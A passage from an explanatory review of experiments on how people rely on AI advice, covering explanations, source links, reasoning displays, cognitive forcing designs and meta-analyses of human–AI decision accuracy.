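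| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

People given an answer without an explanation agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This happened because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

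Explanations raised agreement by 11.0 points for right answers and by 4.6 for wrong ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on both. The rise for wrong answers, on its own, could be due to chance, and the researchers report no significant difference between the two effects. The results are therefore consistent with a general rise in agreement, but also with people becoming slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

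The effect on people's curiosity was much larger. After a wrong answer with neither an explanation nor links, 65% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% after a wrong answer with an explanation. In ordinary use, asking a follow-up question might have led them to discover the error.

Links raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.0, and a difference that large is unlikely to be chance (p = .002). This is evidence that links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The fact-checking experiment had a similar result. Among people who saw only one kind of help, those who read the passages themselves had the best balance of right and wrong verdicts.

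Much of the benefit disappeared when people also got an explanation. Agreement with wrong answers rose from 68.2% to 76.9%, almost the rate for a bare answer. People may see less need to follow a link when the explanation has already told them what they wanted to know. They clicked slightly less often when there was an explanation, although the difference was not quite statistically significant.

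Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When the AI's answer was wrong and came with links, people who clicked got the question right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who didn't click. The figure was about 20% when there were no links. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the difference between those who did and those who didn't may be because more careful people clicked.

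All the links in this experiment led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. Some participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, so invented or irrelevant links could well do harm.

### Contradictions that readers can see

A fluent explanation sometimes contradicts the answer it accompanies. Theta wrongly answered yes to the question about Brazil, but the populations in its explanation were about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America, so Brazil had roughly half of the continent's people. Kim and colleagues found contradictions like this in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers.

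People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent (p = .002). Without an explanation, they agreed with about 73%, so a visible contradiction seems to have cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect and reduced agreement only slightly further.

This comparison is less reliable than the one for links. The contradictions arose by accident on three questions, and the answers to those questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted itself, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also have led people to reject right answers.

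Si and colleagues found some support for this in the reasons people gave for their decisions. When people who saw only ChatGPT's explanation overruled a wrong verdict, about 41% of the reasons they gave were that ChatGPT had contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT said it was false that a politician had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, then gave those same places of death and burial in its explanation. Two-sided explanations gave people a similar clue, because ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for the wrong side and both arguments agreed. A more capable model would probably make fewer mistakes like these, which would make its remaining errors harder to catch.

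To help people catch errors, a contradiction must also be evidence about whether the answer is right. In the used-car experiment, people who could see that the photographs and the technical data conflicted did not correct more errors. The display didn't explain what the conflict meant, and for those cars it was unrelated to whether the answer was right. In the Brazil example, by contrast, anyone who divides one number by the other can see that the answer is wrong.

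### Showing the model's reasoning

Many recent language models write out long reasoning before they answer, and their makers usually show users a summary of it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared the full reasoning and the summary with other explanations. They recruited high-school graduates and gave them science and mathematics problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam, so that participants could follow an explanation but seldom solve the problem. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong.

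The acceptance rates for wrong answers below follow from other figures in the paper:

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

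Because half the answers were right, people could not raise their score just by accepting more of them. People who saw the full reasoning made as many correct judgements as those who saw the arguments for and against. In both groups, the acceptance rate was 21 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but people who saw the full reasoning accepted more of both. These results conflict with Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the arguments for and against made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. All these differences are small for groups of this size, and the improvement from 54% to 60% could be chance.

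Two-sided arguments are still the better choice where errors have serious consequences, because people accepted the fewest wrong answers when shown them. Cohen and colleagues had found larger gains on LSAT questions when explanations covered every option.

The layout of the reasoning may also matter. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, recruited 50 people from university classes and showed them reasoning by GPT-5 in six formats. In the part about errors, each person saw one problem in all six formats. The researchers had planted a single error in some versions, such as a wrong sum or a false premise, and participants had to find the faulty step or report that there was none.

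A *false alarm* here means reporting an error in reasoning that has none. If people did the same with AI advice, they would reject correct answers. Locating an error means picking the exact step where the researchers planted it.

| Format | False alarms | Errors located | Named as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |
| Step by step | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| Step by step, with a vote among five attempts | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
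| Plan, then solution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| Series of smaller questions | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| Template from similar problems | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

The paper doesn't report missed errors separately. Someone who failed to locate an error may have missed it altogether or noticed a problem but blamed the wrong step. With the template, for example, people missed at most 47.8% of the errors.

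Lim and colleagues stress that the formats people liked produced more false alarms. Their example is the series of smaller questions, which participants most often chose as the best format for locating errors and which had the highest false-alarm rate. But participants also located nine in ten errors with it, which supports their choice. The format may have made them more suspicious in general, leading them to report more errors, both real and imaginary. The plan followed by a solution, the overall favourite, did badly both at helping people locate errors and at avoiding false alarms.

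The false-alarm rates are too uncertain to rank the formats. Each participant saw each format once in this part, sometimes with an error and sometimes without, so the rates of 7.7% and 20.8% are consistent with about two people in 26 and five in 24. The differences in locating errors are larger and less likely to be due to chance, but the formats were not all tested in the same way. On factual questions, the researchers planted errors only in the smaller questions and the template. People also saw the same problem six times, so they could catch an error by comparing versions, which a user with a single explanation can't do.

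## Experiments on ways to make people check more

Because explanations can't help people who don't examine them, some researchers have used cognitive forcing to make people think before they accept advice. In one experiment, cognitive forcing cut the share of wrong advice that people accepted from 64% to 48%. In a recent trial with doctors and medical students, forming a view before seeing the AI's answer did not help participants and may have led them to catch fewer errors.

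### Waiting, asking and answering first

Doctors used cognitive forcing, such as checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis, long before researchers applied it to AI advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed the idea in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely examine each explanation and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is.

For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. Each choice had about ten options, so someone guessing would pick the right ingredient 10% of the time and get both choices right 1% of the time.

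A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in 75% of the meals. In the others, it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and four possible replacements, with figures for their carbohydrate and flavour. A participant who compared the list with the photograph could see that, for example, the rice was missing.

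Two plain displays showed the advice and explanation at once, and one of them added the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three forcing designs gave the same explanation but delayed it:

- On demand. People saw the advice only if they clicked a button.
- Answer first. People decided alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- Wait. People saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds.

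Another display offered no AI help. Each of the 199 people in the analysis did two sets of 12 scored meals. The two sets used different displays, and each included three AI errors. Every display with AI advice also had an explanation, so the experiment measures what forcing adds to explanations.

| On meals the AI got wrong | No AI | Plain explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
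| Chose another wrong ingredient | | 27% | 26% |
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient and the best replacement | 18% | 3% | 9% |

With forcing, people corrected more than three times as many of the AI's errors. They still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

The gain was smaller when both the ingredient and its replacement were counted. People copied both of the AI's choices on 30% of its errors with plain explanations and 26% with forcing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures leave out cases where someone accepted the AI's wrong ingredient but chose a different replacement. People who found the right ingredient picked the best replacement about a third of the time, with or without forcing. Forcing seems to have helped people notice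 the AI's mistake but not choose the best replacement.

### What happened to right advice

People chose the right ingredient on 56% of all meals with plain explanations and on 57% with forcing. If they caught more errors without becoming more accurate, they must have rejected more right advice. Buçinca and colleagues don't report how much, but the formula for team accuracy gives an estimate. For plain explanations,

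0.56 = 0.75A + 0.25 × 0.08

so A, the share of right advice accepted, is about 72%. The same calculation for forcing gives about 67%. The fall of 5 points is uncertain, and the true figure could be anything from zero to more than 10.

On these estimates, people were better at telling right advice from wrong with forcing than with plain explanations. They accepted right advice 19 percentage points more often than wrong advice with forcing (67% against 48%), compared with 8 points more often with plain explanations (72% against 64%).

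Even so, if the effects stayed the same size, forcing would lower overall accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 79% of the time.

### Who gained, and who liked it

People found the forcing designs more complex than the plain ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they did not find the task harder, and the drops in trust and preference were small enough to be due to chance. These ratings only partly support the claim in the paper's abstract that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

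The stronger evidence is that people who trusted and liked the AI less tended to correct more of its errors. However, they rated the AI after the task, so catching the errors may have lowered their opinion of it.

The researchers also measured *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants into a higher and a lower half.

| On meals the AI got wrong | Higher half: plain → forcing | Lower half: plain → forcing |
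|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Chose the right ingredient and the best replacement | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly benefits people who already enjoy thinking hard, and could widen the gap between them and everyone else. Only the half of participants who enjoy it more improved significantly on the whole decision. But both halves became much better at finding the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 points. The researchers tested each half separately, and a significant result in only one half is weak evidence that the two differ.

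Forcing lowered average trust from 3.89 to 3.56 in the higher half, the group that seems to have gained most from it, and made those people less keen to use the system. Ratings in the lower half hardly changed.

### Leaving a gap in the explanation

Another way to make people think is to give them only part of the explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network in which each link had a length. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone saw an AI suggestion with no explanation, a full explanation or a partial one.

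An invented example shows why a gap might help. Suppose an AI gives A-B-D-F as the shortest route from A to F, with a length of 14 units. If the explanation shows the whole route, a reader can check the total by adding three numbers, or can just glance at it and agree. If the explanation stops at B, the reader has to look at the network to finish the route, and may then find that the lengths don't add up to 14 or that there is a shorter route through C.

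Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Any extra effort people made to fill in the gaps therefore did not make up for the missing information.

The result is also relevant to Fok and Weld's point that a path to one exit can't prove that the exit is the nearest. To confirm that a route is the shortest, people have to rule out all the others, but they can prove the AI wrong by finding a single shorter one. So an explanation can help people reject wrong advice even when it can't confirm right advice.

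De Jong (2026) adds in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that participants engaged with the cognitive forcing when they felt able to work out the answer themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI. People high in need for cognition also benefited more from explanations in these experiments, which gives some support to the pattern in the meal task.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

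Raees and Papangelis's review lists cognitive forcing among the interventions with positive effects on how people rely on AI. A trial published in November 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, gives reason for caution. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether doctors would notice an AI breaking down. They expected doctors who formed their own view first to be better at this.

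The researchers call their 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 heartbeat recordings and classified them as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The AI gave no reasons. Both groups saw graphs of the sound. In the last block, the graphs came from a different recording, to give participants another sign that something was wrong.

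Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. All the advice in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so accuracy there equals the share of wrong advice that people rejected. That share was 65% for people who saw the AI's answer first and 52% for people who gave their own answer first.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that answering first does harm. The 12.5-point difference in the last block is about one recording per person, and a rough test of that block alone gives p ≈ .09. The difference between the groups changed significantly from block to block (p = .037), but averaged over all four blocks, the groups did about equally well. The last block's results do make a large benefit unlikely, because a rough 95% interval runs from 2 points in favour of answering first to 27 points against it.

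People who answered first often reached the right diagnosis and then abandoned it. Their first answers did not become detectably less accurate over the four blocks, and in the last three blocks they were more accurate than the final answers. But people's confidence in their first answers fell. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

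Those doubts were reasonable at first. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time, the AI really is right 96% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree when only the AI is right (0.96 × 0.20 = 0.192 of cases) or only the doctor is right (0.80 × 0.04 = 0.032). The AI is therefore right in 0.192 / 0.224, or about 86%, of disagreements, so a doctor who always defers to it will do well.

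The number of disagreements should have changed the doctor's mind. Under these assumptions, the doctor and the AI would disagree on about two recordings in ten while the AI worked as advertised, and on eight in ten once it was always wrong. People who answered first were in the best position to notice this, because they had their own answers to compare with the AI's. Yet when asked directly, only 8 of the 24 reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable, compared with 10 of the 24 in the other group.

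In the trial, the simulated AI went from 90% right to 0% within 40 cases, which a real AI would seldom do. The AI always got worse in the same order, so participants' tiredness may also have affected the results. The mismatched graphs make it hard to say what caused the results in the last block.

### What the extra checking costs

| | Meals: plain explanation → forcing | Heart sounds, last block: AI first → own answer first |
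|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 36% → 52% | 65% → 52% |
| Right advice kept | About 72% → 67% | There was no right advice |
| Extra time | 30 seconds per meal in the wait design | A second classification of each recording |

Neither paper reports how long people took with each design, although extra time is the most obvious drawback of forcing. The meal experiment allows a rough estimate. If the wait design worked as well as the three forcing designs did on average, over 100 meals people would correct about five more errors, lose about four answers they would otherwise have got right, and spend 50 minutes waiting. That would not be worthwhile for choosing a meal, but it could be where a missed error has serious consequences.

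Partial explanations avoid a fixed delay, but readers have to work out the missing parts themselves. Full explanations reduced overreliance more, so there is little reason to prefer partial ones if the only aim is to catch errors. Partial explanations might still help people keep their own skills.

De Jong points out that employers often adopt AI to save time, so a tool that slows people down may lose out to a faster one. People may also get used to the prompts and start dismissing them without thinking, as they do with repeated security warnings. Most of the evidence comes from single sessions, which are too short to show whether this happens.

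### Thinking harder and having a way to find the error

To reject wrong advice for a good reason, a person has to look for an error and also have some way of finding it. Cognitive forcing supplies only the first. The experiments that failed can be sorted by which of the two was missing:

| Experiment | Did the design make people think? | Could they find the error? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals, plain explanation | No | Yes, an ingredient was missing from the list | 8% of errors corrected |
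| Meals, cognitive forcing | Yes | Yes, in the same way | 27% of errors corrected |
| Heart sounds, own answer first | Yes | Only by trusting their own ear or counting disagreements | No benefit |
| Maze with a path that turned blue at a wall | No | Yes, at a glance | No errors accepted |

In the meal task, many people shown plain explanations didn't think enough to use the clue on the screen. Many more used it once the design slowed them down. In the heart-sound trial, participants had thought about the recording and often had the right answer, but they had no good way to tell whether they or the AI had made the mistake.

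Jessica Hullman anticipated this problem in a 2022 blog post, *when are cognitive forcing functions interesting*. She argues that interrupting people helps when they are acting without much thought, but that it is harder to help people who reason deliberately from mistaken beliefs. A doctor who believes that the AI is 96% accurate can think carefully about a disagreement and still defer to it. Hullman also suggests using a simple interruption as a baseline, to show how much of the benefit of a more elaborate display comes just from making people pay attention.

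Two other failures with experts or expert decisions look similar. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. Thinking for longer can't reveal whether a patient will become violent. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (2019), O'Sullivan and Schofield gave doctors an exercise meant to counter biased thinking, with no AI involved. The doctors believed it worked, but it did not make their diagnoses more accurate. Prompting a doctor to reconsider can't supply a missing fact about the disease.

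This sorting was done after the results were known, so it is only an interpretation. A proper test would vary both factors in the same experiment, for example by giving people the meal task with or without the list of recognised ingredients, and with or without a wait. If the interpretation is right, the wait should help much more when people can see the list.

What people have to think about may matter too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people use an AI for writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. The AI wrote a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, and some had to do both. A comparison group did neither.

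Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not increase mental effort. Asking both questions may have been no better, or even worse. The question about assumptions may have worked best because it directs people to a likely source of error. For example, a plan for the product reviews might assume that every complaint is about the product, when some are about late delivery, and a reader can check this against the reviews. Imagining a different step also takes thought, but it may not reveal anything wrong with the plan. Participants still rated the question about changing a step as more helpful.

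## Pooled analyses and criticisms of the experiments

Adding explanations to AI advice raises people's accuracy by about one percentage point on average, according to the largest pooled analysis. Sizeable gains when the advice is right and losses when it is wrong can average out to an effect this small. Critics also question whether the experiments resemble real work and whether accepting wrong advice is always a mistake.

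### How a meta-analysis combines experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. The experiments use different tasks and scales, so researchers first convert each result to a common unit, usually the *standardised mean difference*. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary from person to person.

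In the income experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, people were right 73% of the time with the AI's predictions and rules, and 70% with predictions alone. The standard deviation was about 10.6 points, so the effect of the rules was

(73 − 70) / 10.6 ≈ 0.28

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Researchers then average the effects, giving more weight to the more precise results. The analyses below assume that the true effect differs between experiments, because the tasks and participants differ. Some therefore report a *prediction interval*, the range in which the true effect in a new experiment would probably fall.

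### Explained against unexplained advice

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) started with 393 articles. Only nine used comparable tasks and separate groups of participants and reported all the necessary figures. These gave 11 comparisons between explained and unexplained advice, with 999 observations.

The average effect of explanations was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.30. The prediction interval ran from −0.59 to 0.74, so a new experiment could plausibly find clear harm or clear benefit. Explained advice had a much larger effect (0.59) when compared with no help, but that figure includes the benefit of the advice itself.

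Schemmer and colleagues counted confidence scores as explanations, so two of the 11 comparisons, including the one with the most weight, tested only confidence scores. The same choice excluded the experiments by Bansal and colleagues from this comparison, because everyone who got advice in those experiments also saw a confidence score.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a newer analysis that pooled 27 articles, three times as many as the earlier one. Its comparison of explained and unexplained advice included 7,706 participants and found that explanations improved performance by an average of 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which is typical of these experiments, that is a gain of 0.9 percentage points.

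Even this may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or participants dropped from the analysis. The weaker studies reported larger benefits:

| Risk of bias | Average effect of explanations |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

Without the high-risk studies, the average was 0.07 and no longer statistically significant. The newer analysis therefore makes a large average benefit less likely, but it doesn't settle whether there is a small one.

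Haag also found no significant difference between types of explanation, such as feature weights and similar examples. But this grouping doesn't account for how easy an explanation is to check. In the maze experiments, a drawn path and a written list of turns gave the same information, and only the drawn path clearly helped.

### People and AI compared with the better of the two

The broader meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, in 74 papers, that had measured people alone, the AI alone and both together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.23), so there was no complementary performance.

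The gap to the better of the two was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without, which is not a significant difference. This is weaker evidence about explanations than the analyses by Schemmer and Haag, because the experiments being compared also differed in other ways.

Who was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). One set of experiments tested different tasks with the same screen design and an AI that was 73% accurate. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always accepting its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to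 trust the AI.

The most recent analysis looks more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find papers about generative AI, read them and extract the results. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = .002).

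This doesn't show that the explanations caused the larger gain. The AIs that gave explanations may have been better, or may have worked on tasks where people needed more help. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and describe these results as exploratory. They checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

### What an average near zero can hide

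All these analyses pool overall performance, and none separates right advice from wrong advice. Suppose an AI is right on 75% of items in a two-choice task, and explanations raise accuracy by 0.9 points. Very different changes in behaviour would produce this result:

| Effect of explanations | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept all advice slightly more often | +1.8 points | −1.8 points | +0.9 points |
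| People find the explanations very persuasive | +6.0 points | −14.4 points | +0.9 points |
| People catch more errors | No change | +3.6 points | +0.9 points |

If corrections fell by 18 points in the second row, accuracy would not change, so a meta-analysis would record an effect of zero even though people were missing far more of the AI's errors.

The used-car experiment shows how hard it can be to tell whether explanations help people distinguish right advice from wrong or just make them agree more. Mishra and colleagues found that written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. The effect on acceptance did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice (p = .387). That is consistent with people just agreeing more, but the experiment could also have missed a small improvement in their ability to distinguish right advice from wrong.

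Averages can also hide differences between experiments. Raees and Papangelis tallied the effects of various interventions, including explanations, on reliance in the 22 studies they reviewed. Seven studies reported improvement, five reported harm and six found no explicit effect. The tally ignores study size, but it fits the wide prediction interval that Schemmer and colleagues found.

### Long sessions and little feedback

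Participants often judge dozens of items in a row and may stop paying attention. Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023). Their 47 participants matched 50 biographies to professions, either in one session or in ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart. Some also saw highlighted words. Every block of five included one AI error, so the researchers could track overreliance over time.

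Overreliance generally rose during the series, by about 13 percentage points from the first block to the last, and people spent less time on each biography. The short sessions did not reduce overreliance. Participants complained about having so many sessions, so the design may have replaced one kind of fatigue with another. Zhang and colleagues call for further research, since people might also come to trust an AI more over time regardless of how the tasks are arranged.

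Fatigue may therefore increase the overreliance that experiments find. It is less likely to account for a difference between people with and without explanations, because both groups do equally long series of tasks. Written explanations also misled medical students in an experiment with only 15 questions. Still, tired people may not read explanations carefully enough to benefit from them.

Participants may also have too little chance to learn when the AI fails. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. Participants typically did about 30 items in one session, and only ten papers included groups who were told the right answer after each item.

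In experiments that gave people explanations but no feedback, people and the AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone (−0.31). In experiments that gave both, the average was positive (0.30), but the interval from −0.18 to 0.48 included zero. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain these results. Feedback also does not ensure that explanations help. Participants in the review experiments by Bansal and colleagues got feedback after every item, and explanations still did not significantly improve accuracy.

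### AI errors that are too common

Researchers often set up the AI to be wrong on a quarter or even half of the items, because otherwise they would see too few errors to study. An AI people use at work may be wrong much less often.

Researchers can easily fix part of this problem by reporting how often people accept the AI's advice when it is right and how often they reach the right answer when it is wrong. Anyone can then recalculate the team's accuracy for an AI with a realistic error rate. But this works only if people would behave the same way with a more accurate AI, and they probably wouldn't.

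The cost-benefit account of the maze experiments suggests that people would check the AI's answers less if it were more accurate. In the example where a right answer was worth 50 cents and the AI was right 80% of the time, checking was worthwhile if it felt like less than 6 cents' worth of effort. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the limit would fall to 1.5 cents. Experiments with frequent AI errors may therefore understate overreliance among people who know how accurate the AI is.

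### Paid online workers

Many participants are online workers who earn little for being careful, so they may accept wrong advice to finish sooner. In the maze experiments, higher pay reduced overreliance. Participants are also often novices, as in 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis.

The pooled evidence on online workers is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues compared people using AI with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Online workers fell further short of that benchmark than other participants did (−0.29 against −0.14), but the difference was not significant. In the 2026 analysis, online workers gained significantly less from AI than other participants did.

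Weak incentives affect people with and without explanations, so they don't by themselves make the comparison unfair, but the results may not apply to people with more at stake. Two experiments suggest that the main patterns hold under stronger incentives. In one, paths drawn on the maze still reduced overreliance when pay was higher. In the other, medical students followed wrong explanations even though they were paid for accurate answers.

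### Simulated AIs and invented explanations

In some experiments, researchers decide in advance what a supposed AI will recommend instead of using a working one. Seven of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis did this. This method lets researchers control the errors and the explanations, but people may respond differently to the mistakes of a real system.

The use of simulated AIs in experiments does not seem to explain why people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. In the 2024 meta-analysis, the difference was −0.15 with simulated AIs, −0.02 with deep learning models (large neural networks) and −0.59 with simpler models. The 2026 analysis excluded simulated AIs and still found a shortfall.

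Invented explanations are more realistic in some experiments than in others. The human-written arguments for wrong LSAT answers have become more realistic now that language models can write such arguments. The maze paths remain unusual because a wrong path always contained a visible error.

### Too few wrong recommendations

Experiments usually measure the response to wrong advice less precisely than to right advice. Suppose each person in two groups of 60 sees 12 right recommendations and four wrong ones, as in the used-car experiment. Even if every decision were independent, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 5 percentage points for right advice and 9 for wrong advice. An experiment can easily detect that explanations help with right advice and miss an equally large harm with wrong advice.

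More participants would narrow both margins. But if everyone sees the same few errors, the result may still depend on which errors those are. Meta-analyses only partly solve this. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that their method weights results by how much participants vary but doesn't account for the number of items in each experiment, which ranged from about 15 to 500.

The best defence of the existing experiments is that together they cover many different errors. To make full use of this, a meta-analysis would have to pool the rates at which people accept wrong advice, but many papers don't report those rates.

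### When accepting wrong advice is sensible

Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, a person is right 80% of the time, and nothing on the screen shows which recommendations are wrong. The person will be right most often by accepting every recommendation, but the usual measure would then put their overreliance at 100%.

Guo and colleagues deal with this by defining overreliance as following the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker with the same information would.

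In an invented example, a loan officer and an AI disagree about whether each of 100 applicants will repay, so one of them is right about each applicant. The AI is right about 54 of the 60 applicants with salaries, but only 16 of the 40 who are self-employed. The officer can see which applicants are self-employed.

| Decision-maker | Follows AI on salaried | Follows AI on self-employed | Correct decisions |
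|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 60 | 40 | 70 |
| Ideal | 60 | 0 | 78 |
| Ideal, but must follow the AI 80 times | 60 | 20 | 74 |
| Actual officer | 48 | 32 | 62 |

The officer makes 16 fewer correct decisions than the ideal decision-maker, four because the officer follows the AI 80 times instead of 60 (the *reliance loss*) and 12 because the officer follows it in the wrong cases (the *discrimination loss*). Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that a person could improve on the officer or the AI alone, whichever is better. Here that is 78 − 70 = 8, which gives 0.5 and 1.5.

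The ideal decision-maker still accepts six of the AI's 30 errors, because the officer's information isn't enough to identify them. Overreliance on the usual measure therefore can't fall below 20% here without reducing the number of correct decisions. Warning the officer to trust the AI less could recover at most four lost decisions, whereas pointing out that the AI does badly with self-employed applicants could recover all 16.

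Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse the LSAT experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people see where the AI tends to be right, instead of describing how it reached its answer.

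They also reanalysed Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's early experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which even an ideal decision-maker could hardly have improved on the AI. Telling people how accurate the AI was led to a smaller discrimination loss than showing them a heatmap of the review's words.

The size of the discrimination loss depends on how much the ideal decision-maker is assumed to know. Every LSAT question is different, so the main calculation in effect lets the ideal decision-maker learn from the data whether the AI was right on each one, which participants could not know. Guo and colleagues reached the same overall conclusions with a version that groups similar cases together and so assumes the ideal decision-maker knows less.

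The ideal also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The loan example counts all mistakes equally. If lending to someone who won't repay is much worse than refusing someone who would, it may be right to reject more of the AI's recommendations to lend, even if some of them are correct. The usual overreliance rate is still useful to someone whose job is to catch errors, because it measures how many get through, whether or not the person was at fault.

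### What each design can establish

| Design | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Explained advice against no AI | Whether advice and explanation help together |
| Explained advice against the prediction-only condition, overall accuracy | Whether explanations improve decisions at that AI error rate |
| The same comparison, with right and wrong advice reported separately | Whether people agree more or discriminate better |
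| Own answer first, then advice, with an ideal decision-maker for comparison | How much people lose by following the AI too often, and how much by following it in the wrong cases |
| Random assignment of pay, feedback or AI error rate as well as explanations | Whether the effect of explanations depends on these conditions |
| Meta-analysis of randomised comparisons | The average effect on the tasks studied, and how much it varies |
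| Meta-analysis comparing different kinds of experiment | Which features go with better results, but not whether they cause them |

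## Experiments with experts who analyse data or screen proposals

In a recent trial, professional data analysts sided with their AI agent on 86% of methodological decisions, although the researchers had chosen the agent's position by coin flip. In another experiment, people screening proposals for a health competition followed AI advice more often when it came with written reasons, but the reasons did not improve their decisions. These experiments address some objections to earlier work, because the analysts were professionals and the proposals were real. But many of the decisions had no agreed right answer, which makes it harder to tell when following the AI was a mistake.

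### Five decisions with two reasonable answers each

An *AI agent* carries out a task in many steps, for example by writing and running code. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, writes in *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) that people usually assume experts still make the important decisions when they hand work to an agent.

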